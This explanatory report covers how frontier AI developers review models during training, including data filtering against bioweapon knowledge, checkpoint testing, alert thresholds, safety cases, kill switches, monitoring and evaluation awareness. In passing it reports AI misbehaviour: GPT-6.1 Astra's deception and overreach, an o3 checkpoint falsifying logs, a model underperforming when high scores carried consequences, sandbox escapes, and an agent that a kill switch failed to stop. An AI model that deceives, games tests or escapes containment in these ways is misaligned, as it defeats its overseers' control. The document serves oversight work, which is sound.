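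A security review that only asks a language model questions about biology could miss the danger of combining the model with biological tools. Reviewers would need to connect the model to these tools and test what the combination can do, preferably on harmless design problems. Stopping the training run would only prevent the model from getting better at using the tools, many of which would remain openly available.

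A model's skill with biological tools may also appear later than its biological knowledge, because it can gain much of that skill through reinforcement learning on ordinary computer tasks. A checkpoint that uses these tools badly could use them well a few weeks later, even if nobody has trained it on biology in the meantime. The case for testing repeatedly during training is therefore about as strong for this danger as for cyber attacks, though the physical obstacles to a biological attack remain.

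### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Hong's trial, the benchmarks above and the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* all concern biology, and there is no good reason to assume their numbers apply to chemistry.

The best-known example dates from 2022 and did not involve a general language model. Urbina and colleagues reported that a program designed to discover medicines could instead propose toxic molecules. It produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a useful program, but a list of molecules is not yet a weapon. Attackers have known of effective chemical weapons for about a century, so a shortage of designs is probably not their main obstacle.

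The experiment also gives little support to security reviews of very large models, because the program was small and specialized. Rules that applied only to the most expensive training runs would not have covered it.

In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, published an assessment of AI. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the organization expects AI to speed up some chemical research and create new security problems. The newspaper also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that general AI systems can provide useful information at several stages of developing chemical and biological weapons. These systems may help beginners find and understand this information faster than an internet search would. The available studies don't establish how much this increases anyone's ability to produce a weapon.

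The small experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* did test chemistry, but it measured answers to questions, so it is no better evidence of practical success than the virology tests.

Another reason to rank chemical weapons lower is that a chemical agent does not spread from one victim to the next, as a contagious disease does. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker would usually need to make and disperse far more of the agent, so materials and equipment limit the harm more tightly. Better advice might help with production but would not remove that limit.

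A developer already doing a biology review could add chemistry questions with little extra effort. But stopping a training run for chemical risks alone is hard to justify on the present evidence.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The strongest reason for acting early on biological risks is that a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data only before the model has learned from it. After that, the developer has to suppress knowledge the model already has, and O'Brien and colleagues note that others can consistently undo the existing techniques with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. This reason would apply even if nobody ever stole or misused a model before its launch.

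O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested the alternative by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the data, while others got data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. It first searched every document for terms from a list and passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small AI classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to exclude. The process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

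The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their results on unrelated subjects were not noticeably worse. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after training.

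The later safeguards were fragile even without an attack. They quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models showed no more of the filtered-out knowledge than before. A company that adapted a protected model to its own business could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

A thief who stole a filtered model would have to put the missing knowledge back, whereas a model that has only learned to refuse still contains it. Restoring the knowledge may not take much computing. Each attempt in the experiment took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, though a determined attacker could train for much longer. The researchers think that good training material may be harder to get. The relatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material could require scarcer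 expertise. Filtering would therefore be a bigger obstacle for a small group than for a state.

#### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of an AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific summary containing each answer. An agent with internet access might find such material without help. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. That seems right for a single fact on one page, but less so for a capable agent that can combine hundreds of papers.

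The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It made models worse at using the supplied summaries, and combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone. None of the combinations held up when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the relevant text. Trying to teach models false information about biological threats did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

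The experiments used small models that had not learned to follow instructions, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained in its training data. The results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the method would work for the next Claude or GPT, and O'Brien and colleagues call for tests on larger models.

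Filtering can also hinder medical research, because vaccine researchers may need some of the knowledge that a developer removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep this material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. This would also make development safer, since an ordinary checkpoint would not contain the knowledge, and someone who stole the weights would not automatically get the database.

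Filtering training data probably works much better for biology than for cyber attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small part of the data. Finding a software flaw draws on general programming skill, which developers deliberately train and customers pay for. Even if a developer removed every text about hacking, the model could still learn much of the ability through reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

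#### When the decision has to be made

Developers should decide what to filter before pretraining begins. If a review at the end of pretraining finds dangerous biological knowledge, the developer can start again with filtered data, at enormous cost, or rely on weaker protections. A review partway through would leave slightly better options, because the developer could still filter the data that the model had not yet seen, as O'Brien and colleagues did separately for the final stage. However, the model would keep what it had already learned.

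Tests of early checkpoints would still be useful for checking whether the filter was working. Simple knowledge tests are better suited to this than to predicting attacks, because a high score is only weak evidence that someone could build a weapon. If the score stays close to guessing after a serious attempt to teach the model, that is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Filtering matters most for developers who plan to publish their weights, because they can't recall the model or screen what people ask it. Few of them seem to prepare well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

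OpenAI used a more demanding test for its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks, as a malicious user might. A developer that runs such a test only once the model is finished may be able to deal with a dangerous result only by keeping the weights private or repeating most of the training.

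## How would a review during training be carried out?

A review has to begin before there is a model to test, because developers can arrange several protections, such as filtering training data, only before pretraining. Evaluators then test checkpoints while the model trains, and reviewers look again when staff want to start using the model. The basic idea is several years old. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections were missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have put parts of this into practice, mostly since the summer of 2026.

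### Before the run

The developer first forecasts what the model will be able to do, based on the results of the developer's earlier models and the computation planned for this one. Because such forecasts are often wrong, the developer should choose protections that suit the upper end of the forecast. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the new model will be able to break into well-defended networks, the developer should contain it as though it could, until a test shows that it can't.

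Reviewers can then check the preparations against the forecast. They can search samples of the filtered data for hazardous biology that the filter missed, work out which kinds of attackers could steal the weights, and have specialists try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI now uses its own models for part of this last task. In October 2026 it described how it had instructed its strongest models to attack an offline environment for training and evaluation. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real machine), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

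A developer would much rather learn this from an exercise than from a real attack. However, the attackers in the exercise are existing models, and the training run is meant to produce a better one, so the exercise may underestimate what the new model could do.

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run, to keep the burden small. A developer that finds weak security a month before the run can fix it while smaller experiments continue. If it finds the same weakness halfway through, it has to either keep training despite a known risk or pause and leave a very large amount of hardware idle.

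Anthropic's recent delay is an example of a decision at this stage. Mathur reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before pretraining its next model, delaying the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it also assesses their safety and monitorability, meaning how reliably others can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behavior. Dario Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

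Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because it had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

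The objection is correct about verification, because competitors have less reason to copy a delay they can't confirm. The delay may still make the weights safer.

### Testing a checkpoint

The developer decides in advance what will trigger a test. When that trigger occurs during the run, the training software saves a checkpoint, and evaluators test a copy of it.

Reviewers first have to elicit the best performance from a copy of the model. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an online summary of the company's 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to train the model further for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its protections. This training makes the copy more dangerous than the original, so the developer has to guard or delete the copy afterwards.

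Training can continue during the test, which keeps the hardware in use but makes the result slightly out of date. If evaluators take a checkpoint on day 45 of a 90-day run and need ten days to test it, the model will have been trained with 22% more computation by the time they report. That is probably acceptable in the middle of pretraining. It is riskier late in reinforcement learning, when the model is learning to complete long tasks, or when the last result was close to a threshold.

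Evaluators compare the result with the capability threshold and with a lower alert level, at which the developer has to start preparing stronger protections. The developer then has four options.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The result is below the alert level, even after allowing for error | The test may have missed something |
| Strengthen protections while training continues | The result is above the alert level, but the protections should be ready before the model reaches the threshold | The model may improve faster than expected |
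| Pause | The model has reached the threshold, or may reach it before the protections are ready | The weights are still on the servers, where someone could steal them |
| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Training has taught the model behavior that further training might only hide | The developer loses work, and may get the same result again unless it changes the training |

A model can be too dangerous to deploy but safe enough to keep training in a closed environment. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* praises the 2023 framework for setting separate thresholds for deployment and for further training.

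OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was close to a rollback. The company cancelled the release because of the model's deception and overreach, but hoped to reuse the base model, the product of pretraining, for new rounds of reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. This would keep what was probably the most expensive part of the work and discard the part where the problem presumably arose.

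OpenAI made this decision shortly before a planned launch. If the model's honesty declined gradually, testing checkpoints during reinforcement learning might have revealed the problem earlier and saved part of the run. Comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor is also easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable, although it could miss a series of small declines.

Deleting a misaligned checkpoint may not remove its influence. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' answers, so the checkpoint may already have affected its successors. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 call for a way to identify all such uses, so that staff can undo the effects.

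### Tests by computation or by calendar

Early company policies scheduled many tests by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method achieves the same performance with half the computation, a run of the same size counts as twice as large. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added a test about every three months to catch progress from later training.

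Fourfold steps in computation can be far apart in time. If a run lasts 90 days and uses computation at a constant rate, it has used a quarter of its total by day 22.5, so the last fourfold step takes the remaining 67.5 days. At a constant rate, the last step by a factor of k takes up 1 − 1/k of the run.

| Spacing of tests | Share of the run in the last step | Days without a scheduled test, in a 90-day run |
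|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 45 |
| Threefold | 67% | 60 |
| Fourfold | 75% | 67.5 |
| Sixfold | 83% | 75 |

These are the longest gaps the rule allows. A developer that counts from its previous model's computation might have a test fall on a more convenient day, but it could also end up with the full gap.

Spacing tests by multiples of computation, instead of equal numbers of days, makes the expected gain in ability between tests roughly equal. In the formula that Ruan and colleagues used, ability rises with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling adds about the same amount. With twofold steps, the tests before the final one would fall on about days 45, 22, 11, 6 and 3. A developer could skip the early ones as long as the new model is clearly weaker than its predecessor.

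But a thief has more time to act in a 45-day gap between tests than in a three-day one, and the long gap comes when the weights are most valuable. Computation is an even poorer guide to when to test during reinforcement learning. If this stage adds 30% to the total computation, it will not trigger a test under any of the rules above, even though the model may have learned to carry out long attacks. The adjustment for better algorithms covers this in principle, but the developer would have to measure how much the model had improved before it could tell whether a test was due.

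Calendar triggers avoid that problem and also catch capability gains from new tools, which can occur without further training. But the interval between reviews can be longer than the training run. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and has to revise a report if later training changes what the model can do. A 90-day run could start and finish between two scheduled reviews, and the revision rule helps only if someone notices that the model's capabilities have changed.

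OpenAI's newer guidelines use events as triggers, such as the start of a reinforcement learning run or the discovery of a sandbox flaw. Event triggers seem better suited to the incidents of 2026, because the warnings before the Hugging Face attack came from the model's behavior and were unrelated to any fixed amount of computation.

A sensible rule would probably require a test at whichever of these triggers comes first. Testing at twofold steps might be enough for pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a test every two or three weeks would be more useful, with an extra one whenever the model gets new tools or causes a serious alert.

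### Setting the alert level

An alert is useful only if it comes early enough for the developer to do something. If an ability doubles every d months and stronger protections take t months to prepare, the developer should set the alert at

alert level = danger level × 2^(−t/d)

AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. At that rate, a developer that needs four months to prepare would have to set its alert level at about 55% of the danger level. If the developer considered models dangerous once they could complete 16-hour hacking tasks, it would have to start preparing when they could complete tasks of just under nine hours. The percentage applies only to measures that keep doubling, such as task length, and not to a success rate, which can't rise above 100%.

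| Time needed to prepare | Alert level if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Alert level if ability doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 92% |
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 12 months | 17% | 35% |
| 24 months | 3% | 12.5% |

The column for eight months uses AISI's older estimate, from November 2025, and shows the risk of underestimating the growth rate. A developer that relied on it would have set the alert at 71%. At the faster rate, the model would have reached the danger level 2.35 months after the alert, about seven weeks before the protections were ready.

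The right alert level also depends on the time between tests, because the model can pass that level the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. A developer that needs four months' warning should lower its alert level from 55% of the danger level to about 45% if tests are up to 45 days apart, and to 40% if they are 67.5 days apart.

The most expensive security has to depend on long-range forecasts, as the last row of the table shows. Preparations that take two years would have to start when models have 3% of the dangerous ability, so the alert would have to come from a model several generations older than the dangerous one.

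The calculation is only a rough guide because AISI's growth rate may not hold within one training run. No comparable rate exists for uplift in chemistry or biology, so an alert level for those hazards would depend much more on judgment. A developer could use difficult laboratory-planning questions as an early signal, but couldn't calculate how many months of warning they would give.

#### GPT-6 Astra

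OpenAI had much less than four months' warning with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it concluded from preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began launching the model on September 3, which was 27 days after the first finding.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra, and to other cyber-related work, without waiting for proof that they were needed. It had already required monitoring for training and evaluations that used tools, and it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. Some of the work met the new standard, but on August 18 a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded. OpenAI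 was moving safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these steps followed the Astra finding and the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, OpenAI ran smaller training experiments to check the model's behavior and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

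OpenAI was right to treat "may" as enough for stricter handling. But the warning came when the model was already at or very near the danger level, so the company had to stop work to gain time. With an earlier warning, it might have upgraded more of its environments while training continued. It is harder to judge whether 27 days was long enough before launch, because that depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the number of days.

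### The safety case

A test result alone doesn't show that it is safe to continue. Somebody has to explain, in a safety case, why the result, the security and the containment are good enough together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing models as well as deploying them.

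Suppose a company wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for another month. Its main claim would be that this is acceptably safe. It might argue that the model can't reach the internet, citing the results of attempted escapes. Since those attempts may have missed something, it might add that staff would notice an escape and stop the model before it did serious damage, and point to drills and past alerts as evidence. A reviewer can see from this what the conclusion depends on. If someone finds a new hole in the sandbox, the argument about the internet fails, and the company has to ask whether monitoring alone would be enough.

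OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop. The software that scores a model should not have access to its written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should also use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, but only after a separate safety analysis, a sensible condition given how the Hugging Face attack began.

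Monitoring should miss as little as possible, even if this causes some false alarms. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a fixed time, the affected run should pause automatically. Logs of what agents did should go into storage that no one can alter, so that an investigator could trust them even if the model had tried to falsify them.

#### Dissent and vetoes

The guidelines also set out how people should decide. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese news account by 卜, describes the process. Another member of the team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety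 case in their performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

Separate vetoes make it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of recognizing the danger, and judged independently, at least one would object 87.5% of the time. Separate vetoes would also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of safe runs, about 27% of them would be vetoed. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so both the 87.5% and 27% figures are probably too high.

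Mowshowitz would like more veto points, including some for the board and technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants a model's attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That seems a good rule for training, where a failed attempt can give warning, without causing harm, of what a more capable checkpoint might achieve.

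The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and the news accounts describe measures aimed mainly at models that misbehave. A review for biological risks would need further arguments, for instance that a thief couldn't get the weights and that no single employee could use an unrestricted version unobserved. A company could follow the guidelines closely and still be vulnerable to theft or misuse by an employee.

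#### Can anyone write a convincing one?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that reviewers would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while the company pressed them to let work continue, and that they would probably approve dangerous development. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about risk reports, because he doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game.

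Westover also compares a developer that relies on safety cases to a driver who plans to brake only near the edge of a cliff, even though the brakes may be weaker than expected. This objection is mostly to rules that only block deployment. Requiring a safety case before each stage of training would let the developer intervene earlier, and an alert level allows for the time it takes to stop. The objection still partly applies to OpenAI, which had so little warning about Astra.

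His main objection is harder to answer. A safety case's argument about containment can at least be tested, because people can try to break out of the sandbox. The argument that a model is well-behaved is much weaker, since Anthropic's own auditing failed to predict how its models would act in a misconfigured test. Until auditing improves, a safety case for training should probably depend on containment, monitoring and security, with good behavior counted only as additional assurance.

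As a stopgap, Westover prefers simpler restrictions, such as forbidding developers to use any model for AI research until six months after they made it. This would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, but a company would find it much harder to argue its way around the rule. The two approaches are compatible, since a fixed delay could guarantee a minimum amount of time and a safety case could be used to judge whether the developer needs more.

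### Before staff start using the model

A safety case for a closed training environment provides little evidence about what will happen when the model can read company messages and change company code. Reviewers therefore have to repeat the review to cover the wider access, even if the weights are the same.

In its account of November 18, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, OpenAI conducts a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

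For cyber risks, evaluators could give the model the same tools employees would give it and test it on simulated copies of the company's systems. They would check whether it steals credentials, tries to disable monitoring or acts outside its task. For chemical and biological risks, most of the questions are about people. Reviewers would ask, for example, who can use the model without classifiers, whether anyone reads the logs, and how quickly the company would notice a suspicious series of questions.

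A complete review should cover both attacks by the model itself and misuse by employees, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That wording would cover a model that attacks OpenAI's network, but apparently not an employee who asks an unreleased model for help with a pathogen, though other company rules may cover the employee.

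Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The blogger objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The exemption also leaves a gap in this review, because a safety researcher's tools may give the model as much access as anyone else's. But two weeks without the most widespread internal use would allow time for a fairly thorough test.

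### Stopping a run

A decision to pause may be hard to carry out. During training at a large developer, thousands of copies of a model may be running on different machines for different teams, and there may be no complete list of them.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built for this purpose. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must request permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Once someone stops the job, Control Room denies these requests. The model stops answering within 35 seconds, rather than immediately, because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it recovers, so an attacker can't get around a stop by disabling the system. Any job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

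Deciding to stop is the slower part. Under the rules of August 18, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, if OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning is right. It might be too long for a model that could copy its weights or spread malicious software in minutes. In such cases the monitor, also a model, can order Control Room to stop a job without waiting for a person.

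There is some reason to doubt these controls. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, wrote about an incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He thinks AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of a recent drill in which staff stopped a large run, rather than accept a description of the switch.

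### False alarms and late detection

Every part of this procedure has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and says the new security standards have caused great cost and delay. Setting a low alert level and testing often will also produce false alarms.

When a test flags a checkpoint as dangerous, the developer should usually run another test before halting training. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with cheap general tests and adds demanding ones only as models improve. The same approach could work within a training run. Suppose ten of 100 checkpoints are dangerous, and a cheap test detects 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 20% of the others. It would flag about 28 checkpoints, of which only about a third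 would be dangerous. That would be a poor basis for stopping a run, but a good way to decide which checkpoints need an expensive test. The cheap test would also miss about one in 20 dangerous checkpoints, so a developer shouldn't rely on it alone near a threshold.

Pauses are much more expensive. If a run costs $1 billion over 90 days, each day costs about $11 million, and a two-week pause costs about $156 million if the hardware sits idle. The pause would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 1-in-1,300 chance of preventing a $200 billion loss, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. If lost sales made the pause ten times as expensive, the chance would have to be more than about 1 in 130.

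These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the uncertainty about whether a pause would prevent anything. They do show why a developer and the public may disagree, since the developer pays for the delay while other people would bear most of the damage from an attack. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to set its alert level too high.

Idle hardware is also less of a problem than it may seem, because a developer can use the machines for other work, as OpenAI did with its smaller experiments in August. Delay is a more serious problem. Mathur notes that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. Several long pauses could use up a company's whole lead. Westover lists the danger of pausing for too long as one of the problems with safety cases, since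 an adversary might build powerful AI first.

Strict rules can also discourage testing. If a worrying result automatically means weeks of delay, a developer has a reason to test less often or make less effort to draw out the model's best performance. Westover makes a related point about cyber evaluations, which companies might avoid because the tests can cause harm. Tests therefore have to be compulsory and run on a fixed schedule, and the first response to a worrying result should be mild enough for the company to accept.

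The right response also depends on the hazard. If a checkpoint seems unexpectedly good at finding ways out of computer systems, the developer should immediately stop it from using tools, because it could escape during any further hour of reinforcement learning. An unexpected result in biology is seldom as urgent. The developer can restrict access to the weights and to unrestricted versions of the model within a day, let the run continue in its closed environment, and take a few weeks to find out whether the result carries over to laboratory work.

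## Why is it hard to assess a model before it is finished?

A developer can complete every step of a review and still misjudge the model, because the tests are unreliable. Most of the tests' weaknesses apply equally to a finished model and to a checkpoint from halfway through training, so they are reasons to distrust all testing. Only the few difficulties that disappear once the model is finished are arguments specifically against testing early.

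### Difficulties that only unfinished models have

A model that has just finished pretraining may have the knowledge to answer a question but fail to give the answer in a usable form. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of open models at different stages of training, some models answered a question and then wrote another question. A model can therefore score low because it follows instructions badly, even if it has the knowledge.

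*No Second Run* (2026) describes two partial remedies. The researchers gave checkpoints a little training on example answers before testing them, and varied the amount because earlier checkpoints follow instructions less well. They also tested models in several formats and kept the best score. Because the scores are noisy, this slightly overestimates a model's ability, but in a safety test that is better than underestimating it.

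A reviewer also needs to know what a thief could turn the checkpoint into. The researchers behind *No Second Run* trained models on growing amounts of material from one subject and found that for most of them

score ≈ a + b · log(D)

where D is the amount of material and b measures how readily the model learns. If a checkpoint scored 30% after 1,000 examples and 40% after 10,000, the formula would predict 50% after 100,000. However, the researchers used it to compare different models, not checkpoints of one model, and the line has to flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

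The outcome of further training also depends on chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* repeated the same further training eight times on each of several checkpoints.

| Pretraining so far | Best score in eight runs | Average score | Runs that scored above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 462 billion tokens | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| 839 billion tokens | 27 | 17 | 6 |

The best score hardly changed between the two later checkpoints, but success became much more common. A tester who tried once at the middle checkpoint had a three in four chance of scoring 5.5 or less, and might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The tester would have needed 11 attempts at that checkpoint for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

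A good score after further training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that only makes existing behavior more reliable and "creation" for training that lets the model do something it couldn't reach before. The distinction hardly matters for the risk of theft, since a thief could do the same training, but it matters more for the risk from an employee who uses the checkpoint without further training.

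#### Results that go out of date

Later training can change a test result in either direction. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) compares a checkpoint of o3, a reasoning model, with the version that OpenAI launched. In a simulated task that gave the model an incentive to falsify logs, the checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and the launched model in 0.7%. In another test, the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as losing some of its abilities. The rate of misbehavior in that test rose from 1.7% for the checkpoint to 10.8% for the launched model.

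A forecast of the finished model based on the checkpoint's results would have been far too pessimistic about the logs and too optimistic about the other test. But the results did describe the checkpoint, which is what staff run and what a thief would steal during training. This difficulty therefore counts against using early tests to approve a launch, but much less against using them to decide how to guard the model now.

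The obvious remedy is to test again after each stage of training. Setting an alert level below the danger level leaves some room for the model's capabilities to grow between tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) also recommends this precaution, which it calls a "safety buffer". Google DeepMind's policy mentions improvements made after an assessment, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy only 25% for explaining how it accounts for them.

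#### Studies that take too long

Some of the best evidence arrives too slowly to guide a training run. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

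If a full evaluation takes twenty business days, or about a month, a developer that takes a checkpoint every two weeks during reinforcement learning will have taken two more by the time the first is evaluated. It would take four more during the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. A company can wait for results before launching a model, but to wait during training it would have to stop the run.

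Quick benchmark tests calibrated against an occasional long study, as proposed for measuring uplift, would ease the problem. Asking the staff who use the model is even faster, but METR (2026) found that an internal survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey was about automating AI research, but a handful of colleagues would probably be no better at judging a checkpoint's skill in biology.

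#### Safeguards that don't exist yet

Reviewers can't test refusals that the model hasn't learned or classifiers that nobody has built. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers need results from both before and after they add safeguards, because a model with little dangerous knowledge can look safe even if its safeguards are weak. Those weaknesses would then become apparent only in a more capable successor.

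As a stopgap, a developer could run the checkpoint behind the previous model's classifiers. This would give some idea of whether the classifiers can cope with more sophisticated answers, but not of how well the finished model will refuse. The missing safeguards are less of a problem for a review during training. A thief or an employee with an unrestricted version would face no safeguards either, so a test without them matches the danger quite well.

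### Getting the model's best performance

A success in a capability test proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation.

Pimpale and colleagues reported that better tools nearly doubled a model's score, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that this result came from a single model on a single benchmark. The same paper notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the tools for two of the models it tested, and still treats its results as lower bounds. Few evaluators could repeat this work for every checkpoint.

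Attackers can afford the same improvements. The 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that the extra training for such improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, that is less than $1 million, or in the cheapest cases less than $10,000, which a small group could pay.

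Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that testers try as hard as a motivated attacker would. Trying harder would be safer, but Google DeepMind thinks this is probably a poor use of resources, and it admits that there is no clear stopping point because someone can always improve the model's performance further. Even matching an attacker is difficult when the model could be stolen, because a thief would have years to work on it, compared with a tester's few days.

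It makes sense to treat a high score on an early test as firm evidence that the model has a dangerous capability, and a low score as only provisional evidence that it lacks one. Early tests are therefore better grounds for adding protections than for removing them.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes a test as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 transcripts of the model's work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the test transcripts in each group of tests, and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. They seem to have recognized most of the tests by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

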